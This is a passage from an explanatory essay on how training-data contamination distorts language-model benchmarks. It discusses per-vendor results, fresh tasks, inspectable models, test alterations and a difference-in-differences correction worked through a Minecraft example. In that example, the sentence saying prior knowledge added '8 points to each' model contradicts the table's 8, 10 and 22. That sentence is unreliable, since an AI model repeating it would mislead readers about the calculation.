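The easiest improvement is to report each vendor's result instead of an average. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model received a description of its character, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. The researchers changed only the format of the description, for instance from a paragraph to a bulleted list.

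The change in format shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about 77 in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. The average shift, 47.5 points, describes none of the four models well. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek's model would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

Once the models have run, reporting their results separately only takes more space in the paper. But running more models can be expensive. Researchers who answered a survey by Williams and colleagues had spent between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in the previous year. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the claim, so that a conclusion about language models in general needs tests on several vendors' leading models, while an exploratory study needs fewer checks.

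### Fresh tasks

Writing new tasks removes item leakage for every vendor, but good questions are expensive. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, cost more than $120,000 for 448 questions, or about $270 each. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer expert-level test, set aside $500,000 for its questions. Game quests need less expertise and should cost less, but someone still has to check that each can be completed.

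New tasks can also leak into training data as they age. *EXPEREPAIR* (2025), a study of a program-repair tool, used SWE-bench instead of Defects4J because SWE-bench was newer and less likely to have leaked. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* still used Defects4J a year later. By then, OpenAI had found that models from three vendors could reproduce material from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench problems. Researchers can also expose a private test by running it on a vendor's service. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have accidentally leaked 263 tests to OpenAI this way.

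Researchers can sometimes find fresh tasks in data they already have. BugCraft's crash reports date from February 2019 to November 2024, while GPT-4o's training data reportedly end in October 2023. Yapağcı and colleagues noticed that plans for newer versions of Minecraft were more likely to lack a necessary step. They suggest that GPT-4o may not have known the latest rules, but also that the game had become more complex. A comparison of old and new tasks therefore needs a way to measure whether the new ones are harder.

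### Older models and inspectable models

Researchers can write tasks after a model's release, or they can choose a model whose developer published its weights before the test existed. If ENDWEAVER also works with such a model, its success cannot come from leaked quest solutions. Fixed weights also prevent answers from drifting from month to month, as GPT-4o's did in work cited by Ludwig and colleagues.

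Some developers train models only on text from before a known date, which helps with questions about the past. Ludwig and colleagues describe how researchers asked Meta's Llama 2 to use companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 to predict the risks those companies faced. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. A model trained only on text from before September 2019 could not have made that mistake.

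The main drawback of using an older model is that it may fail at a task that a current one would solve, so its failure doesn't show that the current model relied on memory. Hardware can also be expensive. Respondents to Williams and colleagues' survey had spent between $3,000 and $40,000 on machines for running open models. An old model may also have learned a great deal about an old game. Although Llama 2 was trained before any quest written this year, its training data could have included text about Minecraft.

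An evaluator can examine that knowledge directly only in models whose training data is open to inspection, such as the Allen Institute's Olmo models. The evaluator can search the data for the quests and their solutions, and count the pages that explain the game. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) searched for duplicates of items from 83 software-engineering tests and found that the average share leaked was 4.8 per cent for Python, 2.8 per cent for Java and 0.7 per cent for C and C++, though some tests had much higher rates. Low averages like these suggest little item leakage, but they don't measure familiarity with a kind of task. Searching takes storage, computing and staff time, and the result applies only to the inspected model.

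### Twenty ways to alter a contaminated test

Altering an existing test takes less work than writing a new one, and evaluators can often automate it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, tried 20 kinds of alteration with ten models and five tests. They first ran three detection methods and kept only models that showed no sign of having seen any of the tests. They then deliberately contaminated the models by fine-tuning them on the original questions. In one version, they mixed the questions with 20,000 other examples. In a stronger version, they used the questions alone and repeated them three times.

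Sun and colleagues judge an alteration by two measures:

fidelity = share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result (right or wrong) before and after the alteration

resistance = share of altered questions on which a model gets the same result before and after contamination

Comparing total scores can be misleading. Suppose a clean model gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right on a five-question test, and questions 3, 4 and 5 right on the altered version. It scores 60 per cent both times, but its result changes on four of the five questions, so fidelity is only 0.2.

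The table shows average results for some of the alterations on MMLU, the test of 57 school and university subjects.

| Alteration | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, strong contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
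| New factual questions on the same topics | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Replacing words with synonyms barely changed the test and offered almost no protection. Combining six changes, including rewording the questions and reordering the answers, protected the test only slightly better and changed it noticeably. None of the 16 alterations meant to preserve a question's meaning made all five tests significantly more resistant than their unaltered versions. The four methods that had a language model write new questions from the old ones increased resistance on both tests where Sun and colleagues tried them, but their fidelity was low.

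Automatic changes can also spoil a question. One method added background that limited the question "At what age can you vote?" to the United States, which made the original answer wrong. A person has to check for such errors, so automation saves much less work.

These results are a reason not to trust a light rewording, but they may understate how well disguises work in general. Sun and colleagues contaminated their models just before testing them, so the models had no time to forget. Fidelity is also stricter than necessary for estimating average score inflation, because a disguised version can be harder than the original if the evaluator measures how much harder it is. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, a survey by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports that there is no agreed standard for judging tests that change over time.

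### Subtracting the difficulty of the disguise

To measure how much harder a disguise makes a game, an evaluator can give both versions to players who have never encountered the original. They have no memories of it to lose, so any drop in their score comes from the disguise itself. The estimate for each vendor's model is then:

exposure = (model's familiar score − model's disguised score) − (newcomers' familiar score − newcomers' disguised score)

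Economists call this kind of calculation a difference in differences. In the earlier example, the three invented vendors' models scored 68, 70 and 82 on the familiar game. Suppose all three score 55 on a disguised version, and the newcomers score 5 points lower on it than on the familiar game.

| | Familiar | Disguised | Drop | Drop due to difficulty | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
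| Vendor A | 68 | 55 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Vendor B | 70 | 55 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Vendor C | 82 | 55 | 27 | 5 | 22 |

The disguised version shows that prior knowledge added 8 points to each of the three models' scores, a gain that can't be detected from the familiar scores alone. Each model's estimated score without prior knowledge is 60, its disguised score plus the 5 points lost to difficulty.

The calculation does not show where the 8 points came from. All the vendors may have collected the same wiki, or each may have collected different pages about the game. The correction to the scores is the same either way, because the evaluator subtracts each model's whole advantage.

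### What the calculation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the disguise is equally hard for models and newcomers. If its difficulty alone lowers the models' scores by 9 points instead of 5, their exposure is 4, 6 and 18 points. If it lowers them by 13, vendor A's model has no exposure. The differences between vendors stay the same either way, so the newcomers matter only for estimating the exposure that the models share. That estimate is only as reliable as the match between newcomers and models.

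Finding suitable newcomers is therefore important. PPO and the genetic algorithm have no prior knowledge, but they can't replace people here because they receive the state of the game as numbers, without its story, so new names wouldn't lower their scores. People who have never played the game are better, though the disguises that confuse them may differ from those that confuse a language model. For an obscure game, a model could also serve as a newcomer if a search of its training data finds no mention of the game.

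The calculation also assumes that the disguise removes all of the advantage. If the models recognise the game often enough to keep half of their advantage, they will score 59, 60 and 66 on the disguised version, and the estimates of the advantage will fall to 4, 5 and 11. The evaluator also has to keep the disguise private, or later models may learn it.

The disguise must also be consistent with the models' prior knowledge, unlike the altered Minecraft recipes in Lee, Kim and colleagues' experiment. Giving every item an invented name while keeping the recipes' structure mostly avoids this problem.

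The last difficulty is that vendor A's apparent exposure could be due to chance. If each score comes from 400 independent attempts and the newcomers succeed about half the time, the margin of error on vendor A's 8 points is nearly 10 points either way. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 2,300 attempts for each score, including the newcomers' scores. Using the same quests in both versions would reduce the number of attempts needed, but each newcomer should see a quest in only one version, because they would no longer be new to it the second time.

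### A stronger Minecraft test

Cai and colleagues' Minecraft experiment could be adapted to this design. The researchers would give the items invented names, both in the game and in the information ENDWEAVER gives the model, then run the original and renamed versions with each vendor's model. They would also ask each model to plan the quests without ENDWEAVER. Unlike PPO, this baseline has the same prior knowledge as ENDWEAVER. If ENDWEAVER's lead over the baseline was just as large with the invented names, it would probably not depend on knowledge of Minecraft.

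The completion rate would be a poor measure for this test because ENDWEAVER selects sequences that work. The share of the model's original plans that succeed, before any selection, and the share that reach the hardest ending would both be more sensitive to lost knowledge.

The model fees would probably be manageable. ENDWEAVER used about 44,000 tokens of input and 8,500 of output for each Minecraft quest. Running eleven quests once in two versions with five models would take about 4.8 million tokens of input and 0.9 million of output, and 30 repetitions would take about 145 million and 28 million. Most of the work would be in changing the game, recruiting newcomers and writing more quests. With only eleven quests, each one accounts for about 9 percentage points of a model's score, and running the same quest 30 times doesn't show how a model would do on others.
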